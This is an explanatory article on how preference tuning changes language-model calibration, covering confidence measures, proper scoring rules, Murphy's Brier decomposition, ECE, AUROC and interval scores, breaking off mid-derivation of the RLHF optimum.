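# How preference tuning changes the calibration of language models used for high-precision work

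## Preference tuning, confidence and exact work

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which people, or a second model that imitates their judgements, compare answers, and the language model is trained to produce the kind they rate more highly. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions and answer helpfully. However, the people comparing answers do not always know whether a figure is right, and they may prefer an answer that sounds certain to one that hedges. Researchers have therefore asked whether preference tuning worsens a model's calibration, which is the agreement between its confidence and how often it is right. When a calibrated model gives answers at 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. The question matters most where an answer is either exactly right or useless, because someone has to decide which answers to check by hand.

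### From next-token prediction to a chat model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. To write, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

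p(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2, given token 1) × p(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

A base model is a language model trained only on next-token prediction. Its developers run it over a huge text collection and adjust its numerical weights to reduce its prediction error (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). After "The capital of France is", a base model puts most of its probability on "Paris", because such sentences usually continue that way. It may also follow a question with four more questions, as on a page of exam problems. Everything developers do to the model after this training is called post-training.

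Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. The training objective stays the same, but the text now consists of requests paired with good answers. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this step is now standard in many language-model pipelines. OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 when making InstructGPT, using about 13,000 prompts (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). One prompt of the kind OpenAI used asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. The training example pairs that prompt with a story that a hired contractor wrote.

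In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the contractor judges answers instead of writing one. For the bear prompt, the contractor reads several stories that the language model has produced and ranks them. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict such rankings; Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs on 33,000 prompts. The language model then writes answers to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. This last step uses no human labels. In the comparison data, 45.6% of the prompts were requests for generated text such as stories, and 15% were question answering of all kinds. The judgements that shaped InstructGPT therefore mostly concerned matters with no exact answer, and their effect on the model's confidence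 in its arithmetic is not obvious in advance.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of judgement without a reward model. A training example might be a long text with two summaries, one marked preferred and the other rejected. The training rule favours the preferred summary while limiting how far the model moves from a fixed reference copy. RLHF and DPO are the two main forms of preference tuning.

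Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) shares much of its machinery with RLHF, but the reward comes from checking the answer, not from anyone's preferences. In a typical school problem, Verna buys three apples at $1.50, five oranges at $0.80 and six peaches at $0.75, and the model has to work out her change from $20. A program gives the reward if the model's final number is 7. Türkoğlu describes how DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained without prior SFT using rule-based rewards for correct answers and proper format, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on a mathematics competition during training.

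All this takes little computation compared with pre-training. According to figures Türkoğlu quotes, SFT and RLHF for the largest InstructGPT model together used less than 2% of the computation used to pre-train GPT-3.

### Three readings of one model's confidence

The question "How confident is the model?" can be read in at least three ways, and the answers may differ. One prompt in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) contains the sum 33 + 4 and five attempts at it: 37, 37, 40, 36 and 37. This example can illustrate all three readings.

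Token confidence is the probability a model assigns to the tokens of its answer. If it gives "37" a probability of 0.70 after "33 + 4 =", its token confidence is 70%. This can be read directly from the model, but it measures the probability of a particular string, not of the value the string expresses. The model will also give some probability to "thirty-seven" or "The answer is 37", which doesn't count towards "37". Kadavath and colleagues make the same point about "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Longer answers also get lower probabilities because the token probabilities are multiplied together, so researchers often average over the tokens.

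Agreement confidence is the share of repeated attempts at a question that give the same answer. If three of five attempts give 37, the agreement confidence for 37 is 60%. Differences in wording don't affect it, because only the values are counted. Repeated sampling takes more computation, and the result is coarse, since five samples can only yield multiples of 20%. When the model answers immediately with a single token, agreement over many samples approaches the token probability. The two can differ when the model writes out its reasoning first, since each sample may reach its answer by a different route.

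Stated confidence is the figure a model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "95%". The model generates this figure as it does any other text, and no mechanism forces it to match either the 70% or the 60%. Yet a person using a chat assistant normally sees only text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that a model can have good token confidence and poor stated confidence, or the reverse, and that stated confidence is sometimes better for instruction-tuned models. A finding about one reading therefore needs to be tested before it is applied to another.

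Kadavath and colleagues also used a hybrid method. They showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and measured the probability of the token for "true". This method still uses token confidence, but applies it to a second question about the proposed answer.

### Calibration, discrimination and the reliability diagram

A model is calibrated if, for every confidence level p, a fraction p of the answers it gives with confidence p are correct. For example, if it makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*). Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so a single answer can't be calibrated or miscalibrated.

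Someone who has to choose which answers to check needs a model with good discrimination as well as good calibration. Discrimination is the degree to which right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help a user find the errors, because every answer gets the same score. Other models rank their answers well but report every figure far too high. Their users can still find the weakest answers first, but cannot take "95%" literally.

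The reliability diagram is the usual way to show calibration. To draw one, Zhu and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal bins and sort the answers into them by confidence. For each bin, they plot the share of answers that were right on the vertical axis against the average confidence on the horizontal axis. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

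*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) includes a diagram of this kind for questions from the United States medical licensing examination. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, so the point is just under the diagonal. The older GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at a similar probability, so its point is far below the diagonal.

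A reliability diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a striking point may rest on only a few answers. Diagrams from different papers are also not directly comparable, because their methods differ. Kadavath and colleagues, for example, put equal numbers of predictions into each bin and plotted every option, including those the model did not choose.

### What counts as high-precision work

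High-precision work is work in which answers can be checked exactly, a near miss counts as a miss, and errors have serious consequences. In the sum above, for example, 36 is as wrong as 40. Calculating a drug dose, a figure on a tax return or the load on a beam is high-precision work, and so is citing a court case. Summarizing a meeting is not, since two different wordings may serve equally well. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to evaluations in which leading models invented case citations and court decisions with complete confidence, and to wrong drug dosages as a frequent failure in medical question answering.

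When errors are serious, the right-hand end of the reliability diagram matters most, because nobody accepts a dose unchecked at 60% confidence. Suppose a clinic accepts 1,000 answers at an average confidence of 0.96. If the model were calibrated, about 40 would be wrong. At the error rates in the medical study, 70 would be wrong with GPT-4 and 450 with GPT-3.5. A small average calibration error can hide such a gap if most answers fall in other confidence bins.

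Exact tasks are useful for research because a program can mark each answer right or wrong. The measurement therefore does not depend on the kind of human judgement whose effects are being studied.

### Where the question came from

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether language models can judge their own answers. They gave base models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with lettered options and measured the probability the models assigned to each letter. The test sets included BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, and MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration generally improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt.

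The good result depended on the format. Calibration worsened when the model had to write out an option in full. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. This matters for exact work, since a dose calculation comes with no list of candidates and the right value may be one the model never considers. On true-or-false questions, the untuned 52-billion-parameter model was very well calibrated except near the extremes, where it was overconfident. High-precision work relies on the high end of the confidence scale, so this overconfidence affects it directly.

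Kadavath and colleagues then tried models tuned by RLHF from the same base models, in what they called "a quick experiment". The tuned models looked badly miscalibrated. This did not surprise the researchers, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on whatever earns the most reward. They then raised the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities, to 2.5, and this single change largely corrected the calibration on three evaluations. It raises each probability to the power 1/2.5 and rescales the results to add up to one. Four options at 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% become roughly 67%, 11%, 11% and 11%. The most likely option stays the same, so accuracy does not change, but the model's confidence in that option falls.

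A single temperature worked for three evaluations, which suggests that tuning had mostly inflated the model's confidence and left largely intact its information about which answers were right. The evidence is limited because it comes from a side experiment on multiple-choice questions. The researchers also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could correct. Even a "largely" repaired calibration curve may still be inaccurate at confidence levels above 95%.

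A better-known example appeared the following year in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which compares reliability diagrams for the same subset of MMLU before and after post-training. The pre-trained model's results lie almost on the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE is 0.074, about ten times as large. According to the same report, post-training improved performance on measures of factuality, so the worse calibration was not part of a general decline. Few developers have published such a comparison since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration.

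They also describe the GPT-4 report as documenting the effect of RLHF, but the report's plot cannot isolate that effect. It compares the model before and after all of post-training, which included training on example answers as well as preferences, and whatever else OpenAI did. Kadavath and colleagues' experiment comes closer to isolating preference tuning, but they did not report calibration for any intermediate step.

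The stages of post-training may affect calibration differently. Zhu and colleagues, who followed an open model through its training, found that SFT on instructions worsened calibration and that RLHF left it roughly unchanged. *Know When You’re Wrong* (2026) reports instead that SFT improved calibration, while DPO and reinforcement learning made confidence less reliable. The conversational format may also matter, since Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. Comparing a base model with a finished chat model therefore tests post-training as a whole. To test preference tuning, an experimenter needs to put the same questions, in the same format, to the model as it stood just before that stage and just after it.

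## How to score confidence: scoring rules and forecast verification

Comparing a model before and after preference tuning requires a score for its confidence, and a badly chosen score can rank an overconfident model above a calibrated one. Meteorologists have long worked on this problem. Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, described in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* how a weather forecaster could improve his marks by "hedging", or forecasting something other than what he expected. Brier proposed a score for probability forecasts that removes this advantage.

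His method applies directly to language models, because a model's confidence in an answer can be compared with whether the answer is right, just as a forecaster's probability of rain can be compared with whether it rains.

### Proper scoring rules

Let p be the confidence in an answer, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score of that answer is (p − y)², so an answer given at 0.9 scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A model's Brier score is the average over all its answers, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Brier's original version, written for weather forecasts, adds the squared differences for rain and for no rain, which makes it twice as large as the modern one. Figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same version.

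Suppose an answer has a true probability q of being right, and the model reports p. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the reported probability p. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals the true probability q and positive otherwise, so only reporting q gives the lowest expected score. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, and reporting 0.99 gives 0.2941.

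*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if reporting the true probability gives an expected score at least as good as reporting any other. The rule is strictly proper if the true probability gives a better expected score than every other report. The proof above shows that the Brier score is strictly proper.

Many reasonable-looking scores are not proper. One example is the absolute difference between p and y, instead of its square. For the same answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, or 0.7 − 0.4p. This falls as p rises, so reporting p = 1 minimizes it. The average penalty is 0.42 for an honest report of 0.7, but only 0.30 for a false claim of certainty.

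Gneiting and Raftery show this effect in 16,015 records of forecast and observed air pressure in the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast came from five runs of a weather model. The typical error was 1.55 times the spread between the runs, so the forecasts were overconfident. They multiplied the spread by various factors to find which factor gave the best result on each score. Four proper scores were best at factors between 1.62 and 2.41, which correctly widened the forecasts. The linear score, the counterpart of the plain difference above, was best at 0.05, which would have made the overconfident forecasts twenty times narrower.

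Accuracy is also a scoring rule, which Gneiting and Raftery call the zero-one score. The forecaster gets a point if the option it gave the highest probability turns out to be true. This score is proper but not strictly proper. On a two-option question, a model that gives the right option 51% gets the same point as one that gives it 99%. A model's confidence can therefore change a lot without changing its benchmark accuracy.

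Brier intended his score partly to influence forecasters. He wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". Scoring a finished language model doesn't change its behavior, so propriety has the narrower use of keeping the evaluator from preferring the wrong model. The score does influence a model when developers train on it, as *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does with a version of the Brier score for stated confidence.

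### The price of a confident error

The logarithmic score is the other common proper rule. For a stated confidence p, the penalty is −ln p if the answer is right and −ln(1 − p) if it is wrong. If the answer is right with probability q, the expected penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which holds only at p = q, so this score is strictly proper too. Gneiting and Raftery trace it back at least to Good's 1952 work.

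The two scores agree that honesty is best, but they differ greatly in what they charge for a wrong answer given with high confidence:

| Confidence in a wrong answer | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

As confidence in a wrong answer rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the Brier penalty increases by less than a quarter, while the logarithmic penalty triples. This matters for high-precision work, where the difference between one error in a hundred and one in a thousand may determine whether anyone checks the answers. A model that is right 99% of the time but always reports 99.9% confidence understates its error rate tenfold. Compared with reporting 99%, this makes its expected Brier score less than 1% worse, a difference most experiments would be too noisy to detect, but its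 expected logarithmic score about 25% worse.

A result that Gneiting and Raftery take from earlier work explains the difference. Any proper score for a yes-or-no event amounts to an average, over all possible thresholds t, of the losses of a user who accepts answers with confidence above t and rejects the rest. The Brier score weights every threshold equally. The logarithmic score weights each one by 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99. The logarithmic score is therefore a better guide for users who accept only near-certain answers.

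A single wrong answer at a confidence of exactly 1 makes a model's average log score infinite, however good its other answers are. Token confidence rarely reaches exactly 1, but a model can easily write "100%". The Brier score is therefore more practical for stated confidence, and a separate count of confident errors can make up for its weakness near certainty.

### Murphy's decomposition

A poor Brier score can mean that a model's confidence is at the wrong level or carries no information about which answers are right. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, separated these possibilities by splitting the score into three terms. The algebra used above to prove propriety gives a shorter derivation than his.

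Sort a model's answers into groups that share the same confidence. Group k holds a fraction w_k of all the answers, its confidence is p_k, and a fraction f_k of its answers are right. Let a be the model's overall accuracy. Within the group, the average Brier score is (p_k − f_k)² + f_k(1 − f_k), by the same steps as before with f_k in place of q. The score for all answers is the weighted average over the groups:

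Brier = Σ w_k (p_k − f_k)² + Σ w_k f_k(1 − f_k)

The weighted average of f_k is a, and the weighted average of f_k² is a² plus the variance of f_k. The second sum therefore equals a(1 − a) minus that variance, which gives

Brier = Σ w_k (p_k − f_k)² − Σ w_k (f_k − a)² + a(1 − a)

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

The reliability term is the average squared distance from the diagonal of the reliability diagram. Despite its name, it measures miscalibration, so 0 is the best value. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between the confidence groups. It is subtracted, so higher resolution improves the score. Uncertainty depends only on the proportion of answers that are right.

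Three imaginary models show how the terms work. They give identical answers to 100 questions and get 70 right, so the uncertainty term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for each.

Model A assigns 0.9 confidence to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 0.5 to the other 50, of which 25 are right. Confidence equals accuracy in both groups, so reliability is 0. Each group's accuracy differs from the overall accuracy of 0.7 by 0.2, so resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. Uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the Brier score is 0 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.17.

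Model B reports 0.99 where A reports 0.9, and 0.9 where A reports 0.5. B has the same resolution as A because the groups are the same, but its reliability is 0.5 × 0.09² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.08405. Model C reports 0.99 on all 100 answers. The answers therefore form a single group, so C's resolution is 0. Its reliability is 0.29² = 0.0841.

| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Wrong answers above 0.95 |
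|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0 |
| B | 0.08405 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25405 | 0.84 | 5 |
| C | 0.0841 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.2941 | 1.39 | 30 |

Models B and C are both badly overconfident, and their reliability terms are almost equal. Replacing every 0.99 with 0.9 and every 0.9 with 0.5 turns B back into A. C has only one value to replace, though, and the best replacement, 0.7, lowers its Brier score only to 0.21. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows that, in general, reliability is the part of the score that recalibration would recover, and resolution is the advantage of the recalibrated forecast over one that always reports the overall frequency.

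A correction applied afterwards can undo the harm if preference tuning turns a model like A into one like B, but not if it turns A into C, because C's confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The early experiment by Kadavath and colleagues, in which a single temperature largely restored calibration, looks more like the change from A to B. The loss in C may also be confined to one way of measuring confidence, since a model that writes "99%" after every answer may still have informative token confidence.

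Ranking the models by Brier score alone would be misleading. A model that reported 0.5 on every question would score 0.25, slightly better than B, although its confidence would be useless for finding errors. The Brier reliability terms also don't reflect that C makes six times as many confident errors as B, but the logarithmic score does. Siegert's method works for any score, and with the logarithmic score, recalibration would improve the result by 0.33 for B and 0.78 for C.

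#### When accuracy changes as well

Post-training usually changes which answers a model gives, so the uncertainty term changes too. The term is 0.21 at 70% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%. A model that improves from 70% to 90% can therefore cut its Brier score by 0.12 without its confidence becoming any more informative. Gneiting and Raftery similarly warn that weather forecast scores from different places or seasons mix the forecaster's skill with the difficulty of the forecast.

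Meteorologists adjust for this with a skill score, which in the simplest case is 1 minus the ratio of the Brier score to the uncertainty term. It is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for a forecaster who always reports the overall frequency. Model A gets 0.19, B gets −0.21 and C gets −0.40. However, such skill scores are generally not proper, even when they are based on a proper score. Murphy showed that, for the Brier version, the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows, so this is mainly a problem for small test sets.

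Language models also differ from weather forecasters because they influence the outcome they are predicting, which is whether their answers are correct. A model could answer every question wrongly, report a confidence of 0 each time and earn a perfect Brier score. A Brier score for a model's own answers therefore means little unless its accuracy is reported too. For the same reason, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine the Brier score with a reward for correctness when they train models.

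### Expected calibration error and its faults

Studies of language models report the ECE more readily than Murphy's terms, since it can be read as an average gap in percentage points. As a formula, it is

ECE = Σ w_m |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

where w_m is the share of answers in bin m. It resembles the reliability term, with absolute differences in place of squares. Model A has an ECE of 0, B has 0.245 and C has 0.29.

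The ECE is not a proper scoring rule. The uninformative model, which always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, gets a perfect ECE of 0, as does A, whose confidence is far more useful. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense mention this as an advantage of the Brier score, which is 0.21 for the constant model and 0.17 for A. Tuning may therefore improve a model's ECE by making its confidence more uniform.

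The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 50 with a confidence of 0.92 and 50 with 0.98. It gets all of the first 50 right and 45 of the second 50. With ten equal bins, all 100 answers fall between 0.9 and 1. Their average confidence is 0.95 and their accuracy is 95%, so the ECE is 0. If that bin is split at 0.95, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.08 in each half, and the ECE rises to 0.08. The single bin hid this because the first group's underconfidence cancelled the second group's overconfidence. Among the answers marked 98%, which people are less likely to check, 10% were wrong instead of the expected 2%.

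A model may also look calibrated overall because its overconfidence in one subject, such as arithmetic, offsets its underconfidence in another, such as history. For weather forecasts, the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a meteorological group whose online guide describes the standard methods, recommends splitting the data by season, region or intensity, because pooled results can hide differences in performance. It also recommends checking that each part still has enough cases.

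Narrower bins create a different problem because each one holds fewer answers. If a bin holds ten answers given at 0.95, the share that are right can be 0.9 or 1 but not 0.95, so even a perfectly calibrated model shows a gap of at least 0.05. The ECE counts every gap as positive, so these chance differences never cancel out. Small test sets therefore make calibration look worse than it is, and the effect grows with the number of bins.

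Small samples are most troublesome when confidence is near certainty. If 100 answers given at 0.99 confidence include one error, the result matches the stated confidence exactly. But a model with a true accuracy of 97%, and so three times the stated error rate, would make one error or none in about a fifth of such tests. The working group recommends error bounds on verification results, especially for rare events, which should include errors at high confidence.

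Binning can also distort Murphy's decomposition. If B's answers at 0.9 and 0.99 all go into one bin, their average confidence is 0.945 and their accuracy is 70%. The three terms then give 0.060 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.270, although B's actual Brier score is 0.254. The decomposition has lost all of B's resolution, so the repairable model looks just like the irreparable one. Siegert explains that replacing each confidence with its bin average creates a new set of forecasts, and the terms describe those instead of the originals. Overconfident models are especially prone to this error because so many of their answers fall in the top bin.

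Doing without bins doesn't solve the problem either. If every answer has its own confidence value, each group contains one answer, and its accuracy is 0 or 1. Recalibrating each group to its observed accuracy would make the forecasts perfect on those questions, but the correction would not work on new ones. More generally, according to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score*, estimates from a sample overstate what recalibration could achieve. A fair test fits the correction on one set of questions and scores it on another.

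### AUROC as a measure of discrimination

A model can have a perfect ECE with no discrimination, so discrimination has to be measured separately. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer from the model has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 means that confidence ranks them no better than chance.

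Model A has 70 right and 30 wrong answers, which make 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs, the right answer has a confidence of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.5. In another 850 pairs, the two confidences are equal, and each of these ties counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (1,125 + 425) / 2,100, or about 0.74. Model B has the same AUROC because its confidences are higher but rank the answers in the same order. Model C has an AUROC of 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

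The name comes from a curve that plots the share of right answers above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, as the threshold is lowered. At a threshold of 0.9, 64% of model A's right answers and 17% of its wrong ones are above the threshold. The further the curve bends towards the top left corner, the larger the area under it.

The AUROC cannot detect overconfidence because it depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. The working group's guide says that a biased forecast may still have a good ROC curve, which suggests that calibration could improve the forecast. The guide therefore treats the curve as a measure of potential usefulness and recommends using it alongside the reliability diagram. Weather centres still provide both. For example, *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts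 (ECMWF), includes them so that users can be wary of signals that have been unreliable in the past.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider the AUROC less useful for deployment than measures of calibration, but that depends on the job. An accountant with time to check half of model B's answers should start with the ones B marks 0.9, even though that figure is far too high. The unchecked half will be 90% right, compared with 70% for the whole set. With model C, choosing answers by confidence would do no better than choosing at random. But the accountant can't learn from the AUROC that 10% of B's unchecked answers are wrong, and B's confidence in them implies an error rate of 1%.

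The AUROC also averages over all thresholds, so it gives a wrong ordering among doubtful answers as much weight as one among the answers a model is most confident in. High-precision work depends mostly on those confident answers. Two models that both have an AUROC of 0.74 may make very different numbers of confident errors.

### Coverage, sharpness and the interval score

Some numeric questions, such as how much a repair will cost or how many people live in a district, call for a range, or interval. A model might answer that it is 90% sure the value lies between 2 and 4. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. Calibrated 90% intervals have a coverage of 90%.

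Coverage alone is easy to manipulate. A model could give an absurdly wide interval nine times out of ten and one that cannot contain the true value the tenth time, and its coverage would be exactly 90%. A useful interval must also be narrow, a property statisticians call sharpness. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, not on the outcomes. For probabilities, it means values close to 0 or 1, so model C is the sharpest of the three models above and also the worst. Gneiting and Raftery describe the aim of forecasting as maximizing sharpness while remaining calibrated.

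The interval score combines the two requirements. Gneiting and Raftery trace it to work by Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972, and it often goes by the name of the Winkler score. For an interval from l to u at a confidence level of 1 − α, and a true value x, the penalty is

- u − l, if x lies inside the interval
- (u − l) + (2/α)(l − x), if x lies below it
- (u − l) + (2/α)(x − u), if x lies above it

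For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, and each unit by which the interval misses adds 20 to the score. Suppose the true value is 5. An interval from 2 to 4 has a width of 2 and misses by 1, so it scores 2 + 20 × 1 = 22. An interval from 1 to 6 contains the value, so it scores its width, 5. If the true value had been 3, the narrow interval would have scored better, with 2 against 5, so the comparison has to cover many questions.

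The factor 2/α makes the score proper. Raising the upper limit of a 90% interval by a tiny amount d always adds d to the width, but it reduces the penalty by 20d whenever the true value lies above the limit. If the chance of that is more than 5%, raising the limit improves the expected score, and if it is less than 5%, lowering the limit does. The best upper limit therefore leaves exactly 5% above it, and by the same argument the best lower limit leaves 5% below. At a confidence level of 99%, the penalty for a miss rises to 200 per unit, so, as with the logarithmic score, a more confident claim is penalized more heavily when it is wrong.

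The penalty is in the units of the quantity, so in an average, a question about the distance to the Moon would far outweigh one about the length of a pencil. Researchers therefore have to put answers on a common scale before averaging. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models by asking for answers as powers of ten, so an error of one unit means being wrong by a factor of ten.

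Coverage and average width together are not enough to choose between two sets of intervals. Gneiting and Raftery tested three ways of producing 95% intervals on 100,000 simulated forecasts each, and all three had almost exactly 95% coverage. The method with the narrowest intervals had an average width of 3.79, compared with 4.00 for intervals taken from the true distribution, but its average penalty was worse, at 10.64 compared with 9.55. Its intervals shrank to a single point just when the value was hardest to predict. A language model could likewise give wide ranges for easy quantities and narrow ones for difficult quantities, and its coverage would still match the 95% target.

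## What the training objectives predict about confidence

Each training stage adjusts a model's weights to improve one number, the stage's objective. Some objectives reach their best value when the model is calibrated, and others when it is certain of everything. Algebra can therefore show which way a stage pushes confidence, but finding out how far a real model moves requires experiments.

### Why a base model should be calibrated

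Next-token training uses the logarithmic score: the loss on each token of the training text is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. Because token probabilities multiply, the losses on an answer's tokens add up to −ln p(answer), so the objective also scores whole answers. The score is strictly proper, so a model achieves the lowest possible loss when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. *Know When You're Wrong* argues from this fact that pre-trained and SFT models are calibrated.

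But no real model reaches the lowest possible loss. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an argument that rests on a much weaker assumption. They group a model's possible answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count together, and take the total probability of the largest group as the model's confidence. This is the agreement confidence that a very large number of samples would give.

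Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could lower its loss without learning any new facts by reducing the probability of its top answer from 0.7 to 0.6 whenever it is 70% confident, and spreading the difference over the other answers. The average loss would fall by 0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.023 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training should already have made such a simple improvement. Their argument has three steps, and only the first has a complete proof.

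The first step is that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help. Take the questions on which the model has confidence c and accuracy a. Multiply the probability of every wording of its favourite answer by e^t, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to one. The average penalty changes by

ln(1 − c + c·e^t) − a·t

At t = 0, the slope of this expression is c − a, or confidence minus accuracy. If the two differ, a small change in t in the right direction lowers the loss. If they are equal, the slope is zero, and because the curve bends upwards everywhere, no other value of t gives a lower loss.

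The second step assumes that training leaves no "easy wins", meaning improvements the model could easily learn. Nakkiran and colleagues take this assumption from earlier work on classifiers, and a theorem from that work partly supports it. If small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then the best network of a slightly larger size cannot be improved by them. However, the theorem covers only the best network of a given size, which training may not find.

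The third step is to check whether the adjustment is easy for a model that writes one token at a time. An answer that begins with "It" may turn out to be "It's Paris" or "It's Lyon". To make Paris less likely overall, the model has to change the probability of "It" according to how often that opening leads to Paris. If g is the chance of ending at the favourite answer after a given token, the token's new probability is proportional to its old one times (1 − g + g·e^t). Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit added to the model can compute this if the model can supply g, but they don't prove that training will find the circuit.

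The full conjecture is that a base model will be calibrated on a type of question if it can predict, before writing the first token, how its own answers will be distributed. It doesn't have to predict the right answer. Their experiments largely agree with this for base models.

The conjecture has an exception that matters for high-precision work. A model that reasons through a long calculation usually cannot predict its final figure at the start, because if it could, it would not need the reasoning. The conjecture therefore gives no reason to expect calibration in such cases, even in a base model. It also defines "right" by the model's training text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) mentions a misconception that half of all people believe. If half the relevant texts repeat it, next-token training favours a model that repeats it half the time.

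SFT uses the same loss, so the theory covers it too, but the argument is about the loss on new text. If developers train on a small set of example answers many times, the loss on those examples can keep falling while the loss on new ones rises, and calibration may then suffer. This may partly explain why Zhu and colleagues found worse calibration after SFT. For RLHF, DPO and RLVR, the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues neither predicts calibration nor rules it out, so one has to look at what those objectives favour.

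### What a reward does to the probabilities

In RLHF, the reward model gives each answer y a score r(y). Its training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r(1) − r(2)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

A lead of 1 in reward corresponds to a 73% chance of preference, and a lead of 0 to 50%.

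The language model then trains to earn a high average reward while staying close to a reference copy, usually the model as it stood after SFT. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Writing p₀(y) for the reference model's probability of an answer and p(y) for the tuned model's, the objective to maximize is

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/p₀(y))

The second sum is the KL divergence, and the number β sets how heavily it counts. Rafailov and colleagues give a short derivation of the best possible p, a result they credit to earlier work. Define a candidate solution

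p*(y) = p₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln(p*(y)/p₀(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective in place of r(y) turns it into

β ln Z − β Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/p*(y))

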